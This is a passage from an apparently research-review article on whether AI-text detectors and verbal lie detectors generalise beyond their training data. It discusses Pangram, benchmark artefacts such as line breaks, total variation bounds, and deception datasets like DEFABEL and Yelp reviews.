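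A program that always answered "machine" would have scored about 84%, because that share of the texts was machine-written. The low error counts are more impressive. The classifier mistook only one of 243 human texts for machine writing and missed two of 1,227 machine texts. But the same four models supplied both the training and test texts. The classifier may also have been partly detecting the kind of document, since the models had continued journal articles from many fields, while the students had all written up a regression analysis of one of four datasets.

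The later reports are better evidence of a recognisable style, because the assignment and the choice of datasets stayed the same. In 2024 and 2025, the six features that most distinguished the machine texts all became more common in student reports. Present participles, such as "analyzing" and "assessing", rose by 0.93 standard deviations and average word length by 0.89. "Enhance" went from 14 occurrences to 122, in only slightly more reports, and "underscore" from none to 35. Features that Colando and colleagues had learned from four models' journal prose correctly predicted how the students' writing would change, even though the students could use any model with any prompt.

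This can't identify which students used a model. Nobody recorded who did, some may have picked up the style from reading machine text, and very few of the later reports looked entirely machine-written.

### How Pangram learns the difference

The detectors with the best results don't use a short list of features. Pangram, a commercial product, is a neural network that finds its own. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company trained it:

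1. They gathered about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, to keep machine text out of the human examples.
2. They took an initial sample and had language models write a "mirror" of each document, with the same topic and length. For a review, the prompt gave the business, the star rating and the word count. For an essay, a model first thought up a title for the human essay and then wrote a new essay under it.
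3. They trained the network on these pairs, ran it over the rest of the human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged.
4. They had models write mirrors of those difficult documents, added both to the training data and trained again, repeating the process until the detector stopped improving.

The mirrors address the worry about stylistic artefacts. If every human review of a dentist has a machine counterpart about the same dentist, with the same rating and length, the network gains little from learning the topic or the length. The company also removed giveaway phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay". Most examples are so easy that adding more at random stopped helping after about 400,000. The last two steps, known as hard negative mining, train the network on difficult examples, which cut the false positive rate on held-out human documents from 2.29% to 0.02%.

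Emi and Spero also tested Pangram on seven openly available models that had supplied none of its training text. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected at least 99.6% of the texts from each. This is the most direct evidence for the stronger claim, since a detector trained to recognise only the quirks of particular models should have failed on new ones. The evidence is weaker, however, because the company was testing its own product and the seven models were not entirely unrelated to those used in training. Vicuna, for example, is a version of Llama that its developers trained on conversations with ChatGPT. The result also doesn't show which features carry over to new models, because the features a neural network uses are hard to identify.

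### Four detectors, four newer models

Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago provided an outside test in August 2025. They took 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and novel excerpts, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage. They ran all the texts through three commercial detectors and one open-source detector, a RoBERTa network that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, its 2019 model.

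The paper's headline error rates for Pangram are close to zero, but they use thresholds that Jabarian and Imas chose separately for each genre to suit the test passages. These thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, and a real user wouldn't know them in advance. The first two columns of figures below use a fixed threshold of 0.5, and the last uses a threshold set for each detector to keep false positives to about 1%. The ranges in these columns cover the four models.

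| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed | Missed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.05–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.4–13.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | Over 99% |

Pangram also performs well at the fixed threshold. It produced no false positives in 1,992 passages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. GPTZero missed fewer passages than Pangram from three of the four models at that threshold, but it raised a few false alarms.

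The RoBERTa detector did little better than chance, and on news and résumés it usually ranked human passages as more machine-like than machine-written ones. The traits it had learned from GPT-2 were no longer detectable in 2025. GPT-2 was a base model, so this result fits the idea that assistant training introduced the shared style, but it also shows that a stylistic trace can disappear.

Companies keep their training data private, so these results can't show whether Pangram recognised a general machine style or had already been trained on text from these four models. Its makers also keep updating it, and according to Pangram Labs' *Seeing in Pangram Space*, version 3.3 caught more text from newer models, which implies that earlier versions missed some.

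The research group Epoch AI tested that version in June 2026 on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models were given a short prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, Pangram missed none of 297 machine passages. It also flagged none of 495 human ones. Epoch AI then showed the models five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the new pieces and GPTZero missed 11%.

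Pangram missed 1% of the fiction and 25% of the scientific writing. It missed 16 of the 33 passages in which Gemini imitated a scientist. Shan and colleagues' classifier also found stories easiest and scientific abstracts hardest. Similarly, Milička and colleagues found that instruction training had changed the style of GPT-3.5's fiction a lot but hardly changed its academic prose. Scientific writing is already informational and explicit, so an assistant's style probably stands out less there.

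## The case that detectors learn their training data instead

Sceptics accept that detectors can score 97% or 99% on held-out texts, but they dispute what such a score is evidence of. A detector gets that score by separating one collection of human texts from one collection of machine texts, or honest texts from lies. The two collections usually differ in many ways besides who wrote them or whether the authors were lying.

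### Many rules fit the same texts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 human essays, all with several paragraphs and many repeated words, and 1,000 machine essays, all in one block with few repeated words. "Flag single-paragraph essays" sorts them perfectly, and so does "flag essays with few repeated words". Testing on held-out essays from the same collection can't show which rule will hold up better, because both classify every essay correctly. If an update then makes the chatbot insert paragraph breaks, the paragraph rule misses every new machine essay, while the vocabulary rule still catches them all. The training essays don't favour either rule, so which one the detector learns depends on details of the learning algorithm.

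Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) prove a general version of this in *Hitting a Moving Target*. They start with a detector that correctly separates human texts from both old and new machine texts. They then change its answer to "human" only for a group of new machine texts unlike anything in the training data. The altered detector still classifies all the training data correctly, but it gets the whole group wrong. If the learning algorithm is flexible enough to produce either detector, a perfect training score can't rule out the bad one.

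The proof shows only that a bad detector is possible. Evidence that training is likely to produce one comes from other fields. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models for tasks such as medical imaging and language processing. The models in a set differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights. They had equally good held-out scores but behaved differently on tests designed to resemble real use. The researchers call this underspecification, and distinguish it from cases where a misleading feature is so closely tied to the label that a model has to use it to get the best score. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A stylistic artefact can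 mislead every detector that learns from the data, like the ink, or only some of them, like the paragraph breaks in the essays.

Implementation details can greatly affect how well a detector of machine text scores. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) rebuilt a system from a 2023 competition that trained detectors on legal documents, tweets and wiki articles and tested them on news and reviews. The system's original paper and its published code differed on matters such as how to choose the validation texts and when to stop training. Its English score was 0.740 in the original paper, 0.603 when they ran the published code with small changes, and 0.810 in their reconstruction. These are macro F1 scores, the average of the F1 for machine text and the F1 for human text, and guessing gives about 0.5.

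The system combined a fine-tuned neural network with a component that used only word probabilities. In the reconstruction, the network alone scored 0.564 and the word-probability component alone scored 0.887, so adding the network made the system worse. What the network had learned from tweets and legal documents helped little on news and reviews, although the other component was trained on the same texts and worked well on both.

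### When human and machine writing overlap

A detector can also fail because the text lacks the information needed to classify it. A person and a chatbot might both write "Great location, friendly staff", and no detector can identify which of them wrote a given copy.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources overlap. If P_H(x) is the probability that the human source produces the text *x*, and P_M(x) is the same for the machine source, then

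TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(x) − P_M(x)|

where the sum covers every possible text. TV is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. It limits the balanced accuracy of any detector, which is the average of the share of human texts it clears and the share of machine texts it flags:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

Ren and colleagues give a short proof. Every detector clears some set of texts, S, and flags the rest. Its balanced accuracy is ½P_H(S) + ½(1 − P_M(S)), or ½ + ½(P_H(S) − P_M(S)). TV is by definition the largest difference between P_H(S) and P_M(S) for any set, so no detector's balanced accuracy can exceed ½ + ½TV.

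Suppose that every hotel review is blunt, neutral or polished, and that within each kind nothing distinguishes people's reviews from a machine's.

| Kind of review | Share of human reviews | Share of machine reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 50% | 10% |
| Neutral | 30% | 30% |
| Polished | 20% | 60% |

TV is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, so the limit on average accuracy is 70%. The best detector labels blunt reviews as human and polished ones as machine-written. It can label neutral reviews either way without changing its average accuracy. If it labels them as human, it correctly classifies 80% of the human reviews and 60% of the machine reviews, which averages 70%.

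Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit on AUC, which is 0.82 in this example. They also estimated that TV was shrinking as language models improved, so they expected detection to get harder. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, pointed out that TV grows when a detector has more text from the same source. If an account has posted 50 reviews, all by a person or all by a machine, a review site can flag the account if more than 40% of them are polished. An inequality in their proof limits the chance of a wrong verdict to exp(−nδ²/2), where n is the number of reviews and δ is the TV for one review. With 50 reviews and a TV of 0.4, that is about 2%. But the reviews have to be independent and the site has to know that they share a source, so this is less help to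 a teacher who has only one essay to judge.

The bound also applies only to a particular pair of sources. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, objects that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild in an exam write differently. There is no single distribution of machine writing either. A detector for general use has to handle many pairs, including the human and machine sources that are most alike.

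The bound also gives some support to the other side, because a detector's accuracy sets a minimum for TV. A balanced accuracy of 99% implies a TV of at least 0.98 for the sources in the test, apart from sampling error. Pangram's low error rates in the University of Chicago test mean that TV there was probably about 0.97 or more, so overlap is a poor objection to that result. The argument about many rules is unaffected, because it concerns texts that weren't in the test.

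### A boundary in the wrong place

A detector can score badly because its boundary between the classes is in the wrong place or because the classes overlap. Training a new detector on labelled texts from the setting where the old one failed can help show which is true. If the new detector does well, the old one's boundary was in the wrong place. If it also does badly, the classes may overlap, or its features may be too crude to show a difference that exists. Ren and colleagues found that detectors did badly on text from language models they hadn't trained on, but usually scored above 89% on single sentences from a model they had trained on. Test-time adaptation, the remedy they propose, can move the boundary but can't separate classes that overlap.

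The two collections that Pudasaini and colleagues used, PAN CLEF and COLING, show how a boundary goes wrong. One of their features is the number of discourse markers, which are linking expressions such as "however". The averages per text are:

| Collection | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | 0.664 | 0.509 |
| COLING | 0.383 | 0.551 |

A detector trained on PAN CLEF with this feature alone would treat discourse markers as a sign of a human author. If its boundary were halfway between the two PAN CLEF averages, at about 0.59, both COLING averages would fall on the machine side, and the human average would be further from the boundary than the machine average.

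Length explains part of this reversal. The human texts in PAN CLEF average 695 words and the machine texts 575, so the human texts have more room for markers. Dividing average counts by average lengths gives almost the same rate for both, 0.95 markers per 1,000 words for people and 0.89 for machines. In COLING the same calculation gives 1.5 for people and 2.3 for machines. The detector used counts per text, so on PAN CLEF it would mostly have learned that the human texts were longer.

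For nine of the 30 features with published averages, machine texts score higher than human texts in one dataset and lower in the other, though some of the differences are tiny. One of the nine is lexical diversity, the best candidate for a trait that all language models share. Its average is higher for machine texts in PAN CLEF (0.590, against 0.555 for human texts) and lower in COLING (0.608 against 0.626). Length doesn't explain the COLING result, because the machine texts there are slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher lexical diversity.

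Shan and colleagues found some evidence against this view. When they refitted their classifier with one language model or one type of text left out, 10 of its 14 features kept the same direction of effect in all 13 refits. The other four were mostly unimportant. But every refit kept most of the same texts, all from the same research team, so this was a much easier test than moving to another team's collection.

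### From one collection to the other

Pudasaini and colleagues trained four algorithms on each collection, using that collection's 30 most useful features, and tested them on both collections. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) weigh all the features together, while random forest and XGBoost combine many small decision trees. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Algorithm | Trained on PAN CLEF, tested on PAN CLEF | Trained on PAN CLEF, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN CLEF |
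|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

XGBoost had the sharpest drop, from 96.94 to 67.23, when it was trained on PAN CLEF and tested on COLING. Detectors trained on COLING did about as well on PAN CLEF as on COLING, or better. The researchers suggest that COLING's greater variety may have made these detectors more robust, but also that COLING may be harder.

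The second explanation fits the table better. Even detectors trained on COLING scored only 76 to 80 when tested on it. Training on PAN CLEF instead lowered XGBoost's score on COLING by 11 points and random forest's by 5, barely lowered the SVM's, and slightly raised logistic regression's. On PAN CLEF, detectors trained on COLING scored 13 to 19 points lower than those trained on PAN CLEF. Training on COLING and testing on PAN CLEF looks like the better direction in the paper, but it led to the larger drop when detectors were compared on the same test texts.

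The results are unimpressive in both directions. Labelling every text machine-written would score about 77 on COLING, higher than any of the detectors from PAN CLEF scored there. It would score about 78 on PAN CLEF if the test set has the same mix of human and machine text as the validation set. PAN CLEF may be easy because its human texts are unusual. Many are fiction, including books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old works, and others are by people researchers had asked to disguise their style. A detector could do well on PAN CLEF by learning to distinguish old novels from GPT-4o's output.

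The researchers also tested the best detector from each collection on three language models that came out after both collections. These are the shares of machine texts that each detector missed:

| Language model | Texts | SVM trained on PAN CLEF | Random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% | 3.51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% | 18.40% |

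Each detector struggled with a different model, as one would expect if they had learned different rules. If GPT-5.2 simply wrote more like a person than the other models, both detectors should have struggled with it. However, this test contained no human texts, so a detector could get a low miss rate by flagging almost everything. The random forest had wrongly flagged about 74% of COLING's human texts, so its 3% miss rates are weak evidence that it can tell machine-written text from human text. It flagged 82% of Gemini's texts, only slightly more than its rate for human writing.

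The most surprising result came from a third collection, Ghostbuster, which consists of essays, news and creative writing, with machine texts by GPT-3.5 and Claude. Of the four algorithms trained on PAN CLEF, the SVM was chosen because it scored highest on PAN CLEF, but it averaged an F1 of only 64.0 on Ghostbuster. A combination of all four averaged 94.6. (Of the detectors trained on COLING, the best single one averaged 78.6 and the combination 87.1.) PAN CLEF's texts therefore did contain enough information to recognise machine writing elsewhere, but the detector with the highest score on PAN CLEF hadn't learned to use it.

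This is close to what D'Amour and colleagues described. It counts against the view that detectors learn only accidents of their training data, but it is one result on one additional collection. According to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a paper on the same general problem, a good score on new data can also be luck when many rules fit the training data.

### SHAP and the line breaks

Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to find out which features the detectors relied on. SHAP takes the difference between a text's score and the detector's average score, and divides it among the features. A feature's share is based on how much the score changes when its value is added to the detector's input. That change can depend on which other values are already there, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the values could be added. With invented numbers,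 if the average score is 0.60 and an essay scores 0.90, the shares might be +0.20 for having one paragraph, +0.15 for compressing well and −0.05 for uneven sentence lengths, which add up to the difference of 0.30.

On PAN CLEF, the most influential feature was the diversity of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a compression program could shrink the text. In the individual COLING texts that the researchers examined, paragraph count contributed between 0.09 and 0.25 to the score. Compression partly measures length, because very short texts hardly shrink. The machine-written texts that the COLING detector missed shrank the least on average, and their most common length was 14 words.

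Several of the 30 features, such as word count and character count, measure nearly the same thing, so two detectors can rely on different features and still use the same information. The researchers therefore go too far when they argue that a detector of machine authorship itself would rely on the same features everywhere. SHAP also shows only that a detector used a feature, not whether the feature is an artefact.

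Changing the feature and checking whether the detector's verdict changes gives stronger evidence. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) applied this method to the layout of scientific texts. In three benchmark collections of abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, the human abstracts mostly kept the line breaks of their source files, with lines typically 76 characters long, while the machine abstracts were mostly long unbroken blocks. In one of the three collections, every human abstract contained a double space but only 2% of the machine abstracts did, so a program could be 99% accurate by looking for double spaces.

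COLING's arXiv abstracts had a similar problem, as 91% of the human ones contained line breaks but only 26% of the machine ones did. This may explain why paragraph count mattered so much in the COLING detector that Pudasaini and colleagues built, since it counted paragraphs by line breaks. The human texts it correctly labelled as human had a median of 212 words and 17 "paragraphs", and 212 words fill about 17 lines at 76 characters per line.

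Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written texts the line breaks, spacing and punctuation marks typical of the human texts in the same collection, without changing any words. As a control, they gave the same texts a typical machine layout. They tested three public detectors that hadn't trained on these collections. One was a RoBERTa network for spotting ChatGPT's writing, which had originally flagged only 32–44% of the machine-written arXiv abstracts correctly. The human layout reversed 42–58% of those correct verdicts, over and above the control. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector lost 23–35% of its correct verdicts. The third detector was RADAR, which its developers had trained to withstand paraphrasing. RADAR's average score barely changed.

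One collection of paper introductions had the opposite artefact, with line breaks in 24% of the machine texts and none of the human texts. Giving machine texts the human layout, which had no line breaks, made the ChatGPT detector more likely to flag them than in the control. The detector counted line breaks as evidence of a human author, even though only machine texts in this collection had them.

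Removing the layout differences before training raised the macro F1 of detectors trained on the affected collections from 0.33 to 0.65 when they were tested on collections without the problem. This is a large gain but still a poor score. In the seven collections other than the three from arXiv, removing the differences barely affected a simple classifier, which still scored between 0.83 and 0.95 using features such as average word length. Human and machine texts in those seven collections therefore differ in more than layout, but a detector that relies on average word length may not work elsewhere.

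### 80 features and no common signal

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, varied the conditions one at a time. They took 12,000 human texts, divided equally between scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven language models each wrote a counterpart to every text using six prompting strategies, which produced 504,000 machine texts. The strategies included a bare instruction, prompts with three human examples, and having the model criticise and revise its own draft. The researchers removed giveaways such as "Certainly!", bullet points and section titles, and normalised the spacing and punctuation of the human texts.

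One study fine-tuned two neural networks, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, separately on each of 168 combinations of language model, prompt and type of text. All the resulting detectors were nearly perfect on new texts from their own combination. They mostly stayed accurate when the prompting strategy changed, although accuracy fell to 80–89% in tests involving the prompt with three human examples. Detectors trained on texts from the Qwen or Solar models did badly on Llama's texts. Changing the type of text caused the largest drop, with detectors trained on abstracts scoring as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give 50%.

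Detectors trained on news were nearly perfect on news, so human and machine news articles were easy to tell apart, and that drop can't have happened because news is harder to classify. The detectors trained on abstracts put the boundary between human and machine text in the wrong place for news. The 57% is therefore better evidence for the sceptics than XGBoost's 67.23 on COLING, a collection that was hard for every detector.

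To find out why detectors failed, Xia and colleagues measured 80 features, including verb tenses, pronouns and sentence lengths. For each feature, they took the gap between human and machine texts in the training data, subtracted the same gap in the test data, and checked whether this shift correlated with accuracy. Some correlations were strong in single settings. For reviews by Llama, for example, accuracy on other prompts correlated at more than 0.7 with the shift in the number of short sentences. Across all settings, the strongest correlation was 0.42, between the shift in past-tense verbs and DeBERTa's accuracy on other language models. For changes of prompt, none was above about 0.12. The shift in the pronoun "it" correlated at 0.39 with RoBERTa's accuracy on other language models, but at only 0.24 with DeBERTa's. The researchers found no feature that explained all the failures.

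With 80 features, about four should pass the usual 5% test of significance by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, to the overall correlations. For changes of language model, 15 features remained significant for DeBERTa and 28 for RoBERTa. For changes of prompt, two remained significant for DeBERTa and three for RoBERTa. For changes in the type of text, where accuracy fell most, none did for either.

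The strong correlations in single settings are weaker evidence than they look, although those above 0.7 may still be real. Each setting has six prompts and therefore 36 pairs of training and test prompts. Even if the 36 results were independent and none of the features mattered, the largest of 80 correlations would typically be about 0.43. The results aren't independent, because all 36 shifts come from the same six prompts, so larger chance correlations are likely.

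The weak overall correlations are not strong evidence either. The calculation kept the sign of each shift, so it detects a feature only if shifts in one direction hurt accuracy more than shifts in the other. If accuracy falls equally whether the test texts contain more past-tense verbs than the training texts or fewer, the correlation can be near zero even though the feature matters a great deal. The researchers also acknowledge that a correlation doesn't show that the shift caused the failure. They suggest that detectors trained on abstracts probably do badly elsewhere because abstracts contain many passive verbs, but abstracts also differ from news in many other ways. The researchers did not rewrite the passive sentences to see whether the detectors' verdicts changed.

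Each of these detectors was also trained on only one language model, one prompt and one type of text. A commercial developer would reply that no detector on sale is trained so narrowly, and wider training data do rule out many bad rules. For example, a rule that works only on abstracts will fail once the training data include reviews. But variety doesn't help with an artefact that runs through much of the data. COLING's English training set has 610,767 texts from about a dozen domains and several families of language models, and the detector trained on it still relied most on the number of paragraphs.

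## Do the cues to lying hold for new writers and new datasets?

Nobody can tell from a hotel review alone whether its author stayed at the hotel, so training a lie detector requires texts already known to be honest or deceptive. Researchers usually pay people to lie and collect honest texts elsewhere. Ott and colleagues, for example, compared fake reviews written by their recruits with reviews from TripAdvisor. But the fakes in such a collection also differ from the honest reviews in who wrote them, on what site and for what reason, and any of those differences can affect style in ways unrelated to lying.

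### The reviews that Yelp hid

In 2013 Mukherjee, Venkataraman, Liu and Glance tested Ott and colleagues' approach on reviews posted to Yelp rather than written for an experiment. Yelp's software hides suspicious reviews, about a quarter of the total according to *Reviews in motion* (2022), and the researchers treated these as fakes. Accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 89.6% on commissioned fakes, according to *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019). *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features* (2020) reports that Mukherjee and colleagues advised other researchers against using commissioned fakes for this reason.

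One explanation is that people who post fake reviews for profit write more convincingly than a recruit who spends eight minutes on one for a dollar. But the labels may also be wrong. *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (2016) points out that Yelp also tends to hide short or poor reviews. These need not be fake. Suppose a detector is right about 90% of both fake and honest reviews, but half of the reviews that Yelp hid are honest. It would flag only half of the hidden reviews and clear 90% of the visible ones. On equal numbers of each, it would score 70%, close to the real figure, even though it judges 90% of reviews correctly.

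Another drawback of training on Yelp's labels is that the detector learns to imitate Yelp's filter. *Reviews in motion* describes earlier research which found that facts about the reviewer predicted the filter's decisions better than the review's wording did. A low score for style may therefore mean only that the filter relies more on account information than on wording.

### The same phones from two sources

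Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, built a collection of reviews that let them add one artefact at a time. They recruited 1,169 smartphone users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Some participants reviewed the phones they had liked most and least, and were randomly assigned to give either their real opinion or the opposite one. Others invented reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers then gathered Amazon reviews by verified buyers, matched by phone and star rating as far as possible, and assumed they were honest.

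They trained a classifier on word counts, parts of speech and LIWC's categories. Guessing would give 50%.

| How the fake reviews differed from the honest ones | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60% | 70% |
| Honesty and ownership of the phone | 66% | 74% |
| Honesty and source (Prolific or Amazon) | 87% | 84% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | 88% | 88% |

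The last row has the same design as the hotel study and gives nearly the same score. Most of the increase comes from the source of the reviews. The classifier could separate honest Prolific reviews from honest Amazon reviews about as well as it did in the third row. It could use differences unrelated to deception. For instance, Prolific participants used more commas and wrote "smartphone" more often.

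The first row is the better estimate of what lying itself contributes, though it could be too high or too low. Every fake positive review was about a phone its writer disliked, and every honest one was about a phone its writer liked. "iPhone" was among the five strongest signs of honesty in positive reviews, so the classifier may have learned a little about which phones people like, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, because Soldner and colleagues kept only the roughly 390 words that appeared in all the groups. A detector with a full vocabulary might have found more signs of lying.

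### Arguing for what one doesn't believe

Velutharambath and colleagues also removed experience from the comparison. Their three DEFABEL collections label each text by whether its author believed it.

For the first, they took 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had volunteers rate how strongly they believed the possible answers. They kept the 30 statements on which the volunteers disagreed most. In October 2023, 171 German speakers wrote short texts to convince a reader of statements such as "eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion", whether or not they believed them. The participants reported their own beliefs only after writing. Of the 1,031 usable texts, 643 were deceptive.

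This order can cause texts to be mislabelled, because people who argue for a claim sometimes come to believe it. A participant who did so would then report the new belief, and a deceptive text would be labelled honest. The second and third collections, in German and English, therefore asked participants what they believed before they wrote. Each participant saw five pairs of opposing statements, chose the one statement they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave a reason. They then wrote one text for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum. The collections contain 968 German texts and 804 English ones, and half the texts in each language are deceptive.

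The same people therefore wrote the lies and the honest texts, on the same subject and with nearly the same instructions. Knowing whether a claim is true also doesn't show whether its author was lying. The paper includes four English texts about camels, two arguing that the humps store fat and two that they store water. In each pair, one author believed the claim and the other did not.

Some participants appeared to use chatbots, and although the researchers challenged the suspicious cases, they could not be sure they had caught every one. An argument written by a chatbot would contain no cues to what the participant believed, so undetected use would make lies harder to find.

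### The same cues in four collections

Velutharambath and colleagues measured more than 50 of the usual cues in DEFABEL and in four older English collections. The table below covers DEFABEL's English texts and three of the older collections. Each result is a correlation between −1 and 1, where 0 means no relation and a positive number means that honest writers used the cue more. Bold marks results that remained significant after the Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

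| Cue | DecOp (opinions) | Cross-cultural (opinions and friendships) | Open-domain (statements on any topic) | DEFABEL (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | **0.25** | **0.22** | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Exclusive words | **0.10** | **0.11** | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| LIWC's "authenticity" score | **0.22** | **0.28** | **−0.04** | −0.05 |
| Negative sentiment | **−0.22** | −0.01 | **−0.04** | 0.04 |
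| Words for thinking | **0.07** | 0.02 | **−0.09** | 0.02 |
| Proper names | **−0.15** | −0.01 | **0.04** | 0.00 |

The cues are similar in the two collections of opinions, as expected, because researchers gathered both in much the same way. The similarity doesn't extend to the other collections. Words for thinking are correlated with honesty in DecOp but with lying in the open-domain sentences, and the reverse is true of proper names. A detector that learned either cue from one collection would do slightly worse than chance if it used that cue on the other. The open-domain correlations are tiny, though, and are statistically significant mostly because that collection has 7,168 texts.

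In DEFABEL no cue was significant in either language, and the largest correlation in any of the three collections was 0.09. A lack of data doesn't fully explain this, because exclusive words were a weaker cue in DEFABEL's English texts than the pooled evidence would predict. Hauch's average effect for exclusive words is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12, while the 95% confidence interval for the English texts runs from −0.09 to 0.04.

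Length comes closest to an exception. Judging by the signs of the correlations in the paper's tables, the deceptive texts were slightly longer in all three DEFABEL collections, although theory predicts they should be shorter. This consistency suggests a real effect, but even at a correlation of 0.09, a detector using only length would be right about 54% of the time.

### Detectors at chance

The researchers next trained four standard algorithms on the cues and fine-tuned a neural network on the texts themselves. They also asked four language models to judge each author's honesty, giving them only a short instruction and no examples. They tested all of these methods on topics absent from the training texts. The table shows the best macro F1 for each kind of method, where guessing gives about 0.5.

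| Collection | Counted cues | Fine-tuned network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecOp | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Cross-cultural | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Plans for the coming week | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Open-domain | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DEFABEL, English | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| DEFABEL, second German | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| DEFABEL, first German | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The network scored 0.36 because it labelled every text in the first German test deceptive. The English test had only 150 texts, so a detector that scored 51% on it might have a true accuracy of about 58%. But cross-validation on the other 654 English texts also gave accuracies between 48% and 52%, so there is probably little useful signal that these methods could find.

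The researchers told the language models to judge intention rather than accuracy, but the models mostly checked whether the text sounded correct, and so called most texts honest. Mistral 7B labelled all four camel texts honest, and its explanations praised one author for explaining that humps hold fat and another for explaining that they hold water. Asking the smaller models to reason step by step made them lean towards calling texts deceptive, without making them more accurate. Better prompts and larger models, including GPT-4o, didn't solve the problem. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure is weak evidence about current ones. The trained detectors' failure matters more because they had hundreds of labelled lies to learn from.

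Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that DecOp is so much easier because of regularities in how it was collected, but they don't identify them. One possible regularity is that most of the writers shared the same opinions. They gave their real view on subjects such as abortion, euthanasia and cannabis, or argued for the opposite one. If most of them held liberal views, most of the lies would be conservative arguments, and a detector could learn to recognise conservative arguments on four subjects and apply that to a fifth. This is a guess, but it would explain how a detector can pass a test on new topics without recognising lies. DEFABEL would offer no such shortcut, because beliefs about camels and watermelon seeds don't depend on political views.

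### From one kind of lie to another

If lying has a general style, a detector trained on some kinds of lies should catch another kind. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* with FLAN-T5, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on the DecOp opinions, 5,506 accounts of remembered or imagined events, and 1,640 honest or invented plans for the coming week. They put all of each person's opinions in either the training set or the test set, so the model couldn't score well by recognising a writer.

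The paper reports that its model beat earlier benchmarks when trained and tested on the same collection, and when trained on all three collections together and tested on new texts from all three. The paper claims no such success for training on two collections and testing on the third.

A model that succeeds on the mixed test may still fail on an unseen collection. Opinions, memories and plans are easy for a model to distinguish, so it can learn and apply a separate rule for each without using anything that the three kinds of lie have in common. The result is useful to a company that has labelled examples of every kind of lie it will meet, but it is little evidence of a general style of lying.

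Loconte and colleagues also report that concrete wording was the strongest sign of honesty among the plans but the strongest sign of lying among the opinions. This reversal may come from a labelling mistake. They report that the invented plans averaged 54 words and the honest ones 47, but a correlation in Velutharambath and colleagues' table for the same plans implies that the honest ones were longer. One of the two papers has probably swapped the labels. A swap wouldn't change how accurate a detector looks, but it would reverse every cue in the plans. If Loconte and colleagues made the mistake, concrete wording is a sign of lying in both collections.

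In 2023 Velutharambath and Klinger put many deception datasets into a single format, UNIDECOR, so that researchers could train a detector on one and test it on another. The DEFABEL paper cites this work as part of its evidence that cues to lying are inconsistent across domains and that detectors built on them often generalise poorly.

### Partisan style and false news

In news, one style did carry over to new sources. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) used 1,627 articles that nine publishers put out over seven weekdays before the 2016 US election. Three publishers were mainstream, three were hyperpartisan on the left and three were hyperpartisan on the right. BuzzFeed journalists checked the articles claim by claim. The researchers counted an article as fake if it was mostly false or a mixture of true and false, which gave 299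 fakes.

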